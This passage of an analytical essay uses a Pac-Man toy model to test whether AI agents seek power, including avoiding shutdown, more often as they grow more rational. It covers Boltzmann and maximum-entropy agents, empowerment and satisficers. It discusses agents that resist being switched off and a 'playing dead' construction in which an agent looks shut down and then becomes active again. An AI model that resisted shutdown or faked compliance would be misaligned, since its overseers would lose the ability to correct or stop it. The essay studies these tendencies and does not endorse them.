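The result might be specific to the exponential formula, so we repeat the analysis with the agent that draws k options at random from the menu (repeats allowed) and takes the best of them. This agent compares options without error, but its draws may not include the best option on the menu.

If death is worth 10, this agent dies whenever it draws death at least once, which has probability 1 − (2/3)^k. If death is worth 5, it dies when it draws death at least once and never draws the better fruit, which has probability (2/3)^k − (1/3)^k. If death is worth 0, it dies only when every draw is death, which has probability (1/3)^k.

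| Options drawn (k) | Death if worth 10 | Death if worth 5 | Death if worth 0 | Orbit share for survival | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6/6 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 4/6 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 25.9% | 3.7% | 4/6 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4/6 | 66.7% |

With one draw, the agent chooses at random, and every goal favours survival. A second draw lowers the share of goals that favour survival to four sixths, and further draws don't change it. The average probability of death stays the same throughout, because the three probabilities in each row always add up to 1. Adding draws has a similar effect to lowering the temperature, except that the share drops with the first added draw instead of after a long fall in temperature.

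Better search changes which agents survive. With one draw, a Pac-Man agent that values death most survives as often as one that values it least. With ten draws, the first nearly always dies and the second nearly always survives. The agents are better at getting what they want, but the total number of survivors hasn't changed because the orbit contains a fixed mixture of preferences.

### Agents that are worse than random

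Ortega and Lee extend the scale of rationality past randomness by letting the inverse temperature, β = 1/T, take any value, including negative ones. As β goes to plus infinity, the agent maximizes utility. At zero it follows its prior policy. As β goes to minus infinity, it picks the outcome with the lowest utility. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) describes these three cases as a perfectly rational agent, a chance event and a perfectly rational opponent.

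An opponent who controls Pac-Man and wants to give him the outcome he values least would kill him only when death is worth 0, which is true under two of the six goals. Under the other four, some fruit is worth 0, and the opponent would steer him safely to it. Turner and Tadepalli explain the general result by observing that minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative. Flipping the sign of every goal doesn't change the number of outcomes on each side, so the guarantee of n = 2 still holds.

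Pac-Man's orbit share is six sixths when β is between about −0.096 and +0.096, and four sixths outside that range. The two thresholds are equally far from zero only because the utilities 10, 5 and 0 are evenly spaced. The average probability of survival is two thirds at every β, while the average utility he obtains rises from 0 for the minimizer, through 5 for the random agent, to 10 for the maximizer.

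It's hard to find support here for the idea that power-seeking grows with competence. The maximizer, which always picks the outcome it prefers most, avoids death under exactly as many goals as the minimizer, which always picks the outcome it prefers least. The goals differ because the maximizer dies when it ranks death highest and the minimizer when it ranks death lowest.

### When noise does weaken the bias

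Noise does weaken the bias towards survival for any particular Pac-Man who likes a fruit best. If death is worth 0 to him, his chance of survival falls from 100% when he is perfectly rational to 91% at T = 5 and 67% when he chooses at random. So if we already know that an agent's goal calls for power, we should expect a more rational version of the agent to get power more reliably.

For a Pac-Man who likes death best, noise instead raises the chance of survival, from 0 to 33.5% at T = 5. This gain of 33.5 percentage points equals the combined loss for the other goals, which is 24.5 points where death is worth 5 and 9 points where it is worth 0. The gain and losses cancel exactly because the orbit gives each of these goals the same weight.

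Real agents need not come in those proportions. Suppose that 95% of the agents someone builds value a fruit most and the other 5% value death most. Of the 95%, half value death at 5 and half at 0. Perfect agents drawn from this group survive 95% of the time, agents at T = 5 about 81%, and random ones 67%. Here the tendency to survive does grow steadily with rationality, in line with the popular claim.

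Suppose instead that the builders wanted machines that accept being switched off, and made 95% of them rank death first, with the rest split evenly between the other two values. Survival now becomes less likely as these agents become more rational. Random agents survive 67% of the time, agents at T = 5 about 36%, and perfect agents 5%.

Perfect agents survive more often than random ones if fewer than a third of agents rank death highest, and less often if more than a third do. So anyone who thinks greater rationality will make agents of this kind seek more power needs a reason to think these agents' goals favour power more often than a random shuffle of values would. The theorems don't provide one, because they assume every shuffle has equal weight.

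## The agent that errs at each step

The power-seeking theorems cover an agent that picks one of its possible outcomes at random, and such an agent usually survives. The theorems can therefore seem to prove too much, since a Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random doesn't keep his options open but gets eaten by a ghost.

Turner replies that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. A Pac-Man who moves at random ends in one of the few final states that can be reached early in the game. One who heads for a randomly chosen final state probably has to stay alive and clear the first level to get there.

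The noisy agents considered so far always reached the outcome they picked, and their average survival stayed at two thirds. An agent that can make a mistake at every step behaves differently.

### One safe move out of five

At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. An agent that picks an action at random would survive one time in five.

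Suppose an agent doesn't act randomly but cares only about the immediate reward for its first action. Shuffling those rewards among the five actions puts the highest one on a fatal action at least four times as often as on the ladder, so the agent dies under most versions of its goal even though it maximizes perfectly. An agent that cares about where it ends up will climb down the ladder under most versions of its goal, because nearly everything it could want comes after the first few seconds.

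So the same counting argument can favour death or survival, depending on whether we count actions or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli say their results are less worrying in some cases, including when changing the goal can redirect decision-making only across actions, not outcomes, but that such decision-making is also less useful.

### Pac-Man chooses twice

We can model errors at each step by splitting the choice in the three-outcome example into two. Pac-Man first turns left and dies, or turns right and lives. If he lives, he then goes to the cherry or the apple. At each step he makes a Boltzmann choice between two actions, valuing each action at the utility of the best outcome he can still reach after taking it. Turning right is therefore worth as much as the better fruit.

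With two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If turning right is worth g more than turning left, Pac-Man turns right with probability s(g/T). The gap g is −5 under the two goals that value death at 10, +5 under the two that value it at 5, and +10 under the two that value it at 0. Averaging over the six goals gives:

average survival = [s(−5/T) + s(5/T) + s(10/T)] ÷ 3 = [1 + s(10/T)] ÷ 3

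The formula simplifies because s(−x) and s(x) always add up to 1.

| Temperature | Survival if death is worth 10 | Survival if death is worth 5 | Survival if death is worth 0 | Average survival | Orbit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0/6 (all tied) |
| 20 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 62.2% | 54.1% | 4/6 |
| 10 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 73.1% | 57.7% | 4/6 |
| 5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 62.7% | 4/6 |
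| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 4/6 |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 4/6 |

This is the first agent whose average tendency to seek power rises steadily with its rationality. The rise is modest, from a half to the same two thirds as before. The orbit share doesn't rise with rationality, because four goals favour survival at every finite temperature. They all become ties only at infinite temperature.

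The average can now change because Pac-Man's chance of reaching an outcome depends on which outcome it is, as well as on the utilities. At T = 5, he reaches the outcome he values at 10 with probability 73% if it is death but 64% if it is a fruit, because death takes one correct move and a fruit takes two. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry therefore doesn't swap their probabilities, so the earlier argument that the average stays fixed no longer applies.

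This effect also appears in models that researchers use to infer people's goals from their behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) calls it label bias. When the noise enters at each action, the probability of a whole path depends on how many choice points lie along it. The alternative is to apply the noise to whole paths, giving each path a weight that grows exponentially with its total reward. Pac-Man has only one path to each outcome, so noise on whole paths gives the same result as noise on final outcomes, and the average returns to a constant two thirds.

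The two kinds of noise differ most clearly when the agent values every outcome equally. If death, cherry and apple are all worth the same, a Pac-Man with noise on each action turns right half the time, while one with noise on whole paths turns right two thirds of the time, because two of his three paths start that way. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same contrast between an ordinary Boltzmann policy, which picks two equally valuable actions equally often, and a policy that counts paths, which picks an action twice as often if twice as many of the best paths start with it. Whether rationality raises power-seeking in this small example thus depends on whether the agent is built to err on each action or on whole paths.

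### Options are worth less to a clumsy agent

This Pac-Man values turning right as if he would then always choose the better fruit, even though he is as likely to err at the second choice as at the first.

Turner and colleagues also point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their version of POWER for limited agents therefore uses the policy an agent would actually follow. At their fork with five final states, on average an agent acting at random gets the value of a single draw from the reward distribution. Once it can find three of the states, it gets the best of three draws, and once it has mastered the environment, it gets the best of five. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, these averages are 0.5, 0.75 and about 0.83.

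By that measure, a Pac-Man who always acts at random gains nothing by turning right. He'll end up with a random fruit, which is worth 5 on average over the six goals, the same as death. Being alive is worth about 7.0 to a Pac-Man at T = 5 and 8.3 to a perfect one.

If the agent accounts for its own errors, and so values turning right at what it will actually get there, its average survival at T = 5 is 58.4% instead of 62.7%. Average survival still rises from a half to two thirds as T falls, but more slowly at first, because the agent places little value on keeping options that it would waste.

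### Long paths

A single fork makes gaining power look easier than it usually is, because most things that we would call gaining power take many correct steps in a row. Suppose the better fruit lies at the end of a corridor with ten turnings, and a wrong move at any of them leads to the ghost. If Pac-Man values the fruit at 5 more than death, he gets each move right with probability s(5/T) and all ten right with probability s(5/T)¹⁰.

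| Temperature | One move right (gap of 5) | Ten moves right (gap of 5) | Average survival over the six goals, ten moves | Orbit share, ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0/6 |
| 10 | 62.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0/6 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 4.4% | 10.8% | 0/6 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 45.4% | 46.3% | 2/6 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 93.5% | 64.5% | 4/6 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 4/6 |

The popular claim that power-seeking rises with rationality fits this Pac-Man much better. As he becomes more rational, his average chance of survival rises from one in a thousand to two in three, and his orbit share rises from none of his goals to four in six. Above a temperature of about 3.8, he is more likely to die than to live even under the goals that rank death last.

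The rise is steep because small improvements multiply. Between T = 5 and T = 2, his chance of getting a single move right goes up by about a quarter, while his chance of getting ten right goes up tenfold. The change is more abrupt in longer corridors. With ten moves, success climbs from 10% to 90% as the temperature falls from 3.7 to 1.1. With a hundred moves, the same climb happens between 1.33 and 0.73. If agents slowly became more accurate, they would almost always fail at a hundred-step plan for a long time, then fairly suddenly begin to succeed.

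The same calculation applies to survival. If a ghost is always one step away, a Pac-Man at T = 1 that values staying alive 5 units more than dying survives a hundred moves about half the time, and a thousand moves about once in 800 attempts.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that mistakes are independent. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) notes that noise on whole trajectories has a similar property, because once you know the agent's current state, its earlier actions don't help to predict its next one. Real errors are often systematic. The paper instead puts the noise on policies, so an agent with a bad habit keeps it. Suppose that 73.1% of Pac-Men always take the correct turning and the rest always take the wrong one. On any given move, these agents are on average as accurate as agents at T = 5, but 73.1% of them reach the fruit, compared with 4.4% at T = 5. With errors like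 these, success rises in proportion to accuracy and the sudden jump disappears.

The calculation also assumes that every wrong move is fatal, and rationality makes the most difference where mistakes can't be undone. Suppose the corridor were a straight line instead, with the ghost one square to Pac-Man's left and the fruit ten squares to his right, and he could retrace his steps. If he wandered at random, he would reach the fruit before he ran into the ghost one time in eleven. That is nearly a hundred times his chance when he had to get all ten moves right.

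A perfect agent walks the whole corridor under as many as two thirds of its goals only because every wrong turning leads to the same ghost. *From single choice to successive choices* examines the share of an orbit for which it is optimal to make several option-preserving choices in a row, and finds that working out this share requires knowing how far the alternatives given up along the way overlap. In the corridor they overlap completely, so a goal that favours turning off at one fork favours it at all of them. If the ten wrong turnings led to ten different deaths, each with its own utility, only two of the twelve outcomes would be fruits, and a perfect agent would walk the whole corridor under just a sixth of its goals. Long plans make this share rise more steeply as the agent goes from random to perfect, but they can also lower the share that a perfect agent reaches.

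### The guarantee fails before it returns

The theorems' guarantee doesn't hold at high temperatures in the ten-move corridor. Survival still offers two outcomes and death one, yet at T = 5 all six goals favour death. This doesn't contradict the theorem about Boltzmann agents, because that theorem concerns agents that choose an outcome lottery and then receive it.

Turner and Tadepalli offer a conjecture that would cover the corridor. If a series of decision rules converges to a rule with a power-seeking tendency, they expect that under fairly mild conditions the tendency appears after a finite time, before the rules have converged. Their example is value iteration, which computes an optimal policy by repeated approximation. Pac-Man's orbit fits the conjecture, since the four goals that favour survival for a perfect agent all do so once T falls below about 1.9.

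But that threshold applies only to the utilities 10, 5 and 0. If they are divided by a hundred, the threshold also falls by a factor of a hundred. At any temperature above zero, some goals have utilities so close together that Pac-Man acts almost at random and dies in the corridor. So for this agent no single temperature is low enough for every orbit, and the mild conditions would have to exclude goals with arbitrarily small differences between outcomes.

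### When random moves already lead to power

The corridor makes survival hard, but suppose instead that it's easy. Of Pac-Man's ten possible first moves at the junction, nine lead to the part of the maze with the two fruits and one leads to the ghost. A random Pac-Man now survives his first move 90% of the time. A perfect one still survives under four of the six goals, because extra moves to the same part of the maze don't change which outcome he prefers. Going from random to perfect therefore lowers average survival from 90% to 67%.

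The next table varies the share of first moves that lead to the fruits. Pac-Man again gives each move the value of the best outcome still reachable after it.

| Temperature | 1 move in 10 leads to the fruits | 1 in 2 | 2 in 3 | 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 10.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 57.7% | 72.0% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 62.7% | 73.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 50.9% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 80.5% |
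| 1 | 64.8% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| Near 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

At infinite temperature, average survival equals the share of actions that lead to power, and near zero temperature it equals the share of outcomes that require power. Rationality therefore raises power-seeking overall if the second share is larger than the first, and lowers it if the second is smaller. With more than one step, the share of actions becomes the chance that a random walk through the environment ends in the larger region, which is why the corridor gave such a large rise.

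In the last two columns, however, survival rises and then falls as agents go from random to perfect. When two thirds of the moves lead to the fruits, random and perfect agents survive equally often, but agents at T = 5 survive more often than either. In this example, average survival rises steadily only if no more than half of the first moves lead to the fruits.

The hump arises because an almost random agent responds to the size of the differences in value, while an almost perfectly rational one responds only to the ranking of the outcomes. Turning right is worth 8.3 on average and turning left is worth 5, and this gap is exactly the difference in POWER. The first step away from randomness therefore always shifts the average towards POWER in this model. At low temperatures, the agents that rank death highest, which were still surviving by accident, start to choose death.

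Which column is most like the world probably depends on the kind of power. Turner and colleagues mention a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their theorem suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. A robot moving at random would usually miss the vase too, since few of its possible movements hit it. Staying switched on can be like this if nobody is reaching for the switch. Getting hold of a large amount of money, or persuading people to hand over control, is much more like the corridor, because few sequences of random actions lead to either.

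For that reason, the case of the step-by-step agent supports the idea that power-seeking grows with competence more strongly than the choice among final outcomes did. It supports the claim that a more competent agent is better able to gain power, but the number of goals that call for power still limits how far power-seeking can rise.

### Agents that are nearly perfect

There is little published theory on agents that err at each step, and without a general theorem we have to work through examples. Turner and colleagues left suboptimal policies to future work. The newest of the power-seeking theorems that Thorstad listed in 2026 comes from a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramar, which Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) describe as a study of optimal policies. Their own paper, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, does cover agents that fall slightly short of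 optimal.

They call a policy ε-optimal if, from every state, its value is less than ε below the best possible. The definition limits how much an agent's mistakes cost it, without saying what form they take. Applied to the three-outcome example, it gives a useful bound. If Pac-Man values death at 10 and the better fruit at 5, each percentage point of survival costs him 0.05, so an agent within 1 point of perfect must survive less than 20% of the time. The same reasoning for the other goals puts average survival for any ε-optimal agent, with ε no larger than 5, between

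2/3 − ε/10 and 2/3 + ε/15

With ε = 1 the range is 57% to 73%, and with ε = 0.1 it is 65.7% to 67.3%. These ranges hold for any kind of mistake and any corridor length, although in a long corridor an agent needs very accurate moves to stay within ε. Once an agent is close to perfect, further improvement can't change the average much in either direction.

Gunter and colleagues mainly ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will still accept it in a slightly different one. They fix a known reward function and mark some states as safe, meaning that the agent can't leave them once it enters. An environment counts as safe if every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state within N steps on average. They measure the difference between two environments by comparing their rewards and transitions, then the transitions that follow those, and so on. They prove that if a safe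 environment changes by a small enough amount, every policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new one reaches a safe state within N + 1 steps on average.

This result is about changing environments, but it also has a consequence for increasing an agent's rationality. If a goal favours shutdown by a large enough margin that every policy within ε of optimal shuts down, the optimal policy does too. A designer who has established this for a known goal can therefore improve an agent within that band without making it resist shutdown.

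But the condition is very demanding. Pac-Man never meets it, even under a goal that ranks death highest, because a policy that goes for a fruit once in a million games is still nearly optimal, and in that game it never shuts down. Gunter and colleagues concede that requiring shutdown with probability 1 may be too strong, and that the permitted change in the environment may be extremely small. They also think it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever build near-optimal agents for real-world goals, though it may be possible in restricted settings such as chess.

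Noise can even make an agent look safe when it isn't. They point out that if every step carries an added 1/N chance of shutdown, any agent will shut down within N steps on average, whatever its preferences. The Pac-Man at T = 1 with a ghost always beside him is an example. He prefers to live, but he errs about once in 150 moves, so he reaches the terminal state after about 150 moves on average. That isn't accepting shutdown in any ordinary sense, and at a lower temperature he would survive far longer.

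Their theorem also needs the safe states to be clearly different from all others. Gunter and colleagues show how safety can fail without that condition, in an example they call playing dead. They add a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that one action gives a small reward and a small chance of leaving the state. An agent that keeps choosing that action looks switched off for a long time and then becomes active again. The new environment can be as close to the original as you like, and no nearly optimal policy in it ever reaches real shutdown.

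The example is less sinister than its name suggests, because the construction redirects every route to shutdown into the lookalike state. The off switch no longer works, so the agent hasn't had to find a way around it. The agent controls only whether it uses the exit, and competence affects that choice. An agent acting at random would take the exit action only some of the time, while one that can see the value of getting out takes it at every step and so leaves sooner.

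Gunter and colleagues also have a result for agents that needn't be near-optimal for any reward function, including language models that pick each word fragment with some randomness. Such a model gives almost any output at least a tiny probability, so they no longer require the model to shut down with certainty. Instead, they bound how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the model's inputs change. The bound assumes a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover further training that changes the policy.

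## The agent rewarded for acting randomly

The noisy agents so far were all failing at something they were trying to do. Many learning algorithms add a reward for acting randomly, so the agents they produce are noisy by design. Engineers do this because an agent that keeps varying its actions explores more and copes better with disturbances. But such an agent also gets more reward where it has more options, so it has a reason to keep its options open whatever its goal is.

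### Adding randomness to the objective

Engineers call this method maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If an agent takes each action a with probability π(a), the entropy of its choice is:

H = −(sum over a of π(a) × ln π(a))

The entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action, and ln n when it is equally likely to take any of n actions. The agent maximizes the expected total, over all steps, of reward + T × H. As Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, the best policy for this objective is a Boltzmann choice at each step, with an unusual way of valuing what lies ahead. The value of a choice point is:

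V = T × ln(sum over actions of e^(Q/T))

Here Q is the value of taking an action, including everything that follows from it. When the temperature T is close to zero, V is close to the value of the best action. At higher temperatures, V is larger because it also includes the reward the agent expects for choosing unpredictably.

For a Pac-Man who values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, at T = 5, the fork between the two fruits is worth 5 × ln(e¹ + e⁰), or about 6.6. He compares this with 10 for death and turns right 33.5% of the time, exactly as often as he survived when he made a single Boltzmann choice among the three outcomes. The Pac-Man who erred at each step valued the fork at 5 and turned right 26.9% of the time.

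The match follows from the probabilities of Pac-Man's two choices. He turns right with probability (e^(c/T) + e^(a/T)) ÷ Z, where c and a are the values of the cherry and the apple, and Z is the sum of the exponentials for all three outcomes. He then picks the cherry with probability e^(c/T) ÷ (e^(c/T) + e^(a/T)). The product of the two is e^(c/T) ÷ Z, the Boltzmann formula. So average survival is again two thirds at every temperature, as it was when the noise applied to whole paths.

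In the corridor with ten turnings, ten paths end at the ghost and one at each fruit, so the ghost gets extra weight. At infinite temperature, this Pac-Man reaches a fruit one time in six, while the one who pressed buttons blindly did so about once in a thousand. He does better because he takes his later random choices into account. At the first turning he goes the right way with probability 11/12, since eleven of the twelve paths lie beyond it. His average survival rises as the temperature falls, to 26% at T = 5 and 67% near zero, so rationality still raises survival in the corridor.

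### When luck intervenes

The equivalence holds only in a deterministic environment with no discounting. Levine derives the method by treating reward as evidence that the agent behaved optimally, and inferring from it which actions the agent probably took. If the environment involves chance, the same evidence also implies that the agent was probably lucky.

Suppose that at T = 1 an agent can choose either 5 for certain or a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of nothing. The gamble's expected value is 0.1, but its value under the inference method is ln(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99), or about 5.4, so the agent gambles 60% of the time. Levine describes such an agent as assuming it has some influence over the dice.

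His remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let the agent adjust only its own choices. The agent then values an action at the average of V over the states that might follow, and it gambles 0.7% of the time. In *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart (2010) had developed a general principle for problems like this one, where an agent learns relevant information only as it goes along.

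With this correction the agent behaves sensibly, but its outcomes no longer follow the Boltzmann formula, because where it ends up depends partly on chance. It also counts options differently. Suppose all outcomes are worth zero, and an action leads, on a coin flip, to either a dead end or a room with a thousand outcomes. The agent values this action as highly as one that always leads to a room with about 32 outcomes, the square root of a thousand.

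### The price of an option

If survival offers n outcomes that are each worth u, the value formula simplifies to:

V = T × ln(n × e^(u/T)) = u + T ln n

The agent values having n equally good options more than having only one, by T ln n. If it values death 5 points above each of n equally good surviving outcomes, it still prefers to survive when T is greater than 5/ln n.

| Surviving outcomes (n) | Bonus at T = 1 | Survival wins above | Probability of survival at T = 1 |
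|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Never | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.7 | T = 7.2 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 2.3 | T = 2.2 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | T = 0.72 | 87.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | T = 0.36 | 99.99% |

A perfect agent with this goal would die every time. Noise and a large number of options together make almost any agent keep its options open, even one whose goal favors dying. With a thousand fruits, the average over an orbit is already close to 1, so the bonus matters mainly for the rare goal that ranks death first, such as the goal of a machine built to accept being switched off. With a million equally good alternatives at T = 1, the designer would have to make shutdown worth about 18 points more than each alternative for the machine to choose it 99% of the time.

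Lowering the temperature T shrinks the agent's bonus for each random choice, but the bonuses add up over a long life. Each free choice between two equally good actions adds T ln 2, or about 0.69T. At T = 0.1, without discounting, 73 such choices are enough to outweigh a 5-point preference for death. If the agent discounts each successive choice by 1%, the total bonus can't exceed about 69T, so the preference for death holds as long as T is below about 0.07.

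The same logarithm appears in models of how drivers choose routes. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) calls the standard model's drivers "choice-loving" because they always prefer more options, and it adds a parameter that penalizes junctions with many exits.

### Many actions, one result

This bonus rewards randomness in the choice of actions, whether or not the actions lead to different states. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example where that matters. An agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the available actions earn +1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and take only actions that earn +1.

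At T = 1, though, the good state is worth about −0.6 to a maximum-entropy agent and the bad state about −0.3, because in the bad state it can act completely randomly without losing any more reward. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, settled on the bad state. PPO, a standard algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used as the comparison without entropy maximization, found the good one. In a quadrotor simulation with realistic dynamics, PPO learned to follow a path and Soft Actor-Critic did not.

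More training wouldn't fix this, since the objective rewards the bad choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in any environment, one can add states that leave the truly optimal policy unchanged but push the maximum-entropy policy at a chosen state towards any behaviour, including the worst available.

The T ln n bonus favours survival only if living agents have more actions than dead ones. If a dead agent had a thousand actions that did nothing, and a living agent had fewer, the bonus would favour death. The bonus disappears if the agent is rewarded for entropy relative to a uniform choice among its available actions, because this subtracts ln n from the entropy in any state with n actions. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that this small change removes the preference for states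 with many actions.

### Behaviour without a goal

Some researchers have dropped the goal and kept only the entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a physical force that pushes a system towards states from which its future could unfold in more ways:

F = T_c × (gradient of S_c(x, τ))

S_c is the entropy of all the paths the system might follow from state x over a time τ, and T_c sets the strength of the push. They simulated four systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. A disc knocked a smaller disc into a narrow tube to free an object inside. They compared this to an animal using a tool. Two discs jointly pulled a string to bring an object within reach. Interesting behaviour appeared only when T_c was high and τ was long compared with the timescale of the system's own motion.

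Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula can't explain the simpler results. If the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, and the entropy of a step depends only on the amount of noise. In these simulations the noise is equally strong everywhere, so every starting point has the same path entropy and the force is zero. Walls that absorb the particle would change this, but Wissner-Gross and Freer said that theirs reflect it. Kappen allowed that with hidden variables the formula might still work for the tool and string examples, but not for the box or the pole. The objection looks serious because it applies to the mechanism, not just to the grander claims about intelligence. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis criticized those claims in the *New Yorker*, although Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, thought they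 were mainly attacking what Wissner-Gross had said in a video for his start-up rather than in the paper.

Under the maximum occupancy principle proposed by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent maximizes the discounted sum of α × (entropy of its actions) + β × (entropy of the states that follow), with no other reward. Food matters to the agent only because it can't move without energy, and death is bad because it leaves it only one action forever.

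They tested this in a world of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Their occupancy agent, with β set to zero, stored energy and wandered through all four rooms, but headed straight for food when it was about to starve. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, and an agent that moved at random soon died. In another test, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The occupancy agent led the cat around an obstacle in either direction about equally often, while an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. The reward-seeking agents also acted at random some of the time, and the experimenters adjusted how often so that they lived about as long as the occupancy agents, which means the comparison shows a difference only in how varied their behavior was. A simulated four-legged robot also learned to walk, jump and spin with no instruction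 to do so.

These agents fit the popular claim about rationality much more closely. An agent that moves at random and one that plans for maximum occupancy both behave unpredictably, but only the planner stays alive to keep doing so. No reshuffled goal makes death attractive here, so better planning can keep raising survival up to the limit the environment allows. This result depends heavily on the assumption that death has only one action. If every state, including death, offered the same number of actions, an agent with β = 0 would have no reason to prefer any state to another.

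The second term can produce odd preferences. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an agent control of a fence around a randomly moving pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time when β was 0 and nearly all the time when β was 1. They call this behavior a basic form of altruism. The same term can also draw an agent into a room where its actions have no predictable effect, although more far-sighted agents spend less time there.

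### Options as a means and as an end

Empowerment is a related measure that counts results instead of actions. It is the most information an agent's actions could carry about the states that follow. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent that can choose perfectly among N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment. Pac-Man has 1 bit at the fork between two fruits and would have about 10 bits if he could choose among a thousand fruits. A dead Pac-Man has 0 bits, even with a thousand buttons to press, because none of them affects what happens next.

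Agents that maximize empowerment keep options open without necessarily using them. In the four-room world, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that these agents went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a reason for choosing the middle. In environments with finitely many states, highly empowered states lie at the centre of what the agent can reach, where it can adapt to whatever reward comes later. This result doesn't hold in general when states vary continuously.

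That makes empowerment resemble POWER, but a high score on either doesn't show whether an agent wants options for their own sake. An agent that wants power only as a means to its goal gives up its options once it knows what it wants. Suppose Pac-Man values the cherry at 10 and the apple at 5, and must choose between a one-way door to the cherry and a fork that leads to either fruit. A perfect Pac-Man is indifferent between the door and the fork, and takes the door if choosing the fork reduces his reward at all. A maximum-entropy Pac-Man at T = 5 values the fork at 11.6 and the door at 10. He is more likely to choose the fork, although he'll then end up with the apple more than a quarter of the time.

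Watching a maximum-entropy agent choose among outcomes wouldn't reveal that it is rewarded for acting randomly, because an error-prone agent that makes a Boltzmann choice among the same outcomes behaves identically. Choosing the best outcome more reliably would help the error-prone agent, but it would take away randomness that the maximum-entropy agent is rewarded for.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that ideal agents seek power in both ways. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable environment, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own behaviour. They write a form of empowerment as the mutual information between actions and results, minus the gap between the agent's predicted policy and the optimal one. As Self-AIXI learns, this gap shrinks to zero, and they conclude that the agent has maximized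 empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because closing the gap removes a penalty but doesn't increase the mutual information, which is the part that measures control. A Pac-Man who values death most could learn to predict his own optimal policy perfectly and walk into the ghost with the gap at zero. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes two senses of empowerment, one based on what an agent could do in a state and the other on what it will do given its preferences. Once an agent optimizes for something, the range of actions it would take narrows, so its empowerment in the second sense shrinks. The same paper argues that exploring can still increase empowerment in the first sense, even if the agent doesn't have that as a goal, because an agent that is less uncertain about the world can control more of it.

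## Agents that stop short of the best: satisficers, quantilizers and penalised training

If an agent might do harm by pursuing its goal too hard, it could be built to pursue that goal less hard. It could accept any outcome that is good enough, or it could start from behaviour that people already trust and depart from it only a little. Only the second approach reliably makes an agent less likely to seek power, and only when the trusted behaviour rarely involves seeking it.

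### Accepting anything good enough

A satisficer picks with equal probability among the options that meet its threshold. Turner and Tadepalli use a threshold of 3 in the Pac-Man example, which rules out only the outcome worth 0. If death is worth 10 or 5, death and one fruit meet the threshold, so Pac-Man survives half the time. If death is worth 0, only the fruits meet the threshold, so he always survives.

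| Threshold | Survival if death is worth 10 | Survival if death is worth 5 | Survival if death is worth 0 | Orbit share | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 6/6 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 2/6 (four tied) | 66.7% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4/6 | 66.7% |

As Pac-Man's standards rise, the orbit share drops from six goals to two and then goes back up to four, so there is no clear trend linking rationality to power. The average stays at two thirds, as it did for the Boltzmann agent, because the satisficer also ignores the outcomes' labels. His average utility does increase with his standards, from 5 at the lowest threshold to 7.5 at the middle one and 10 at the highest.

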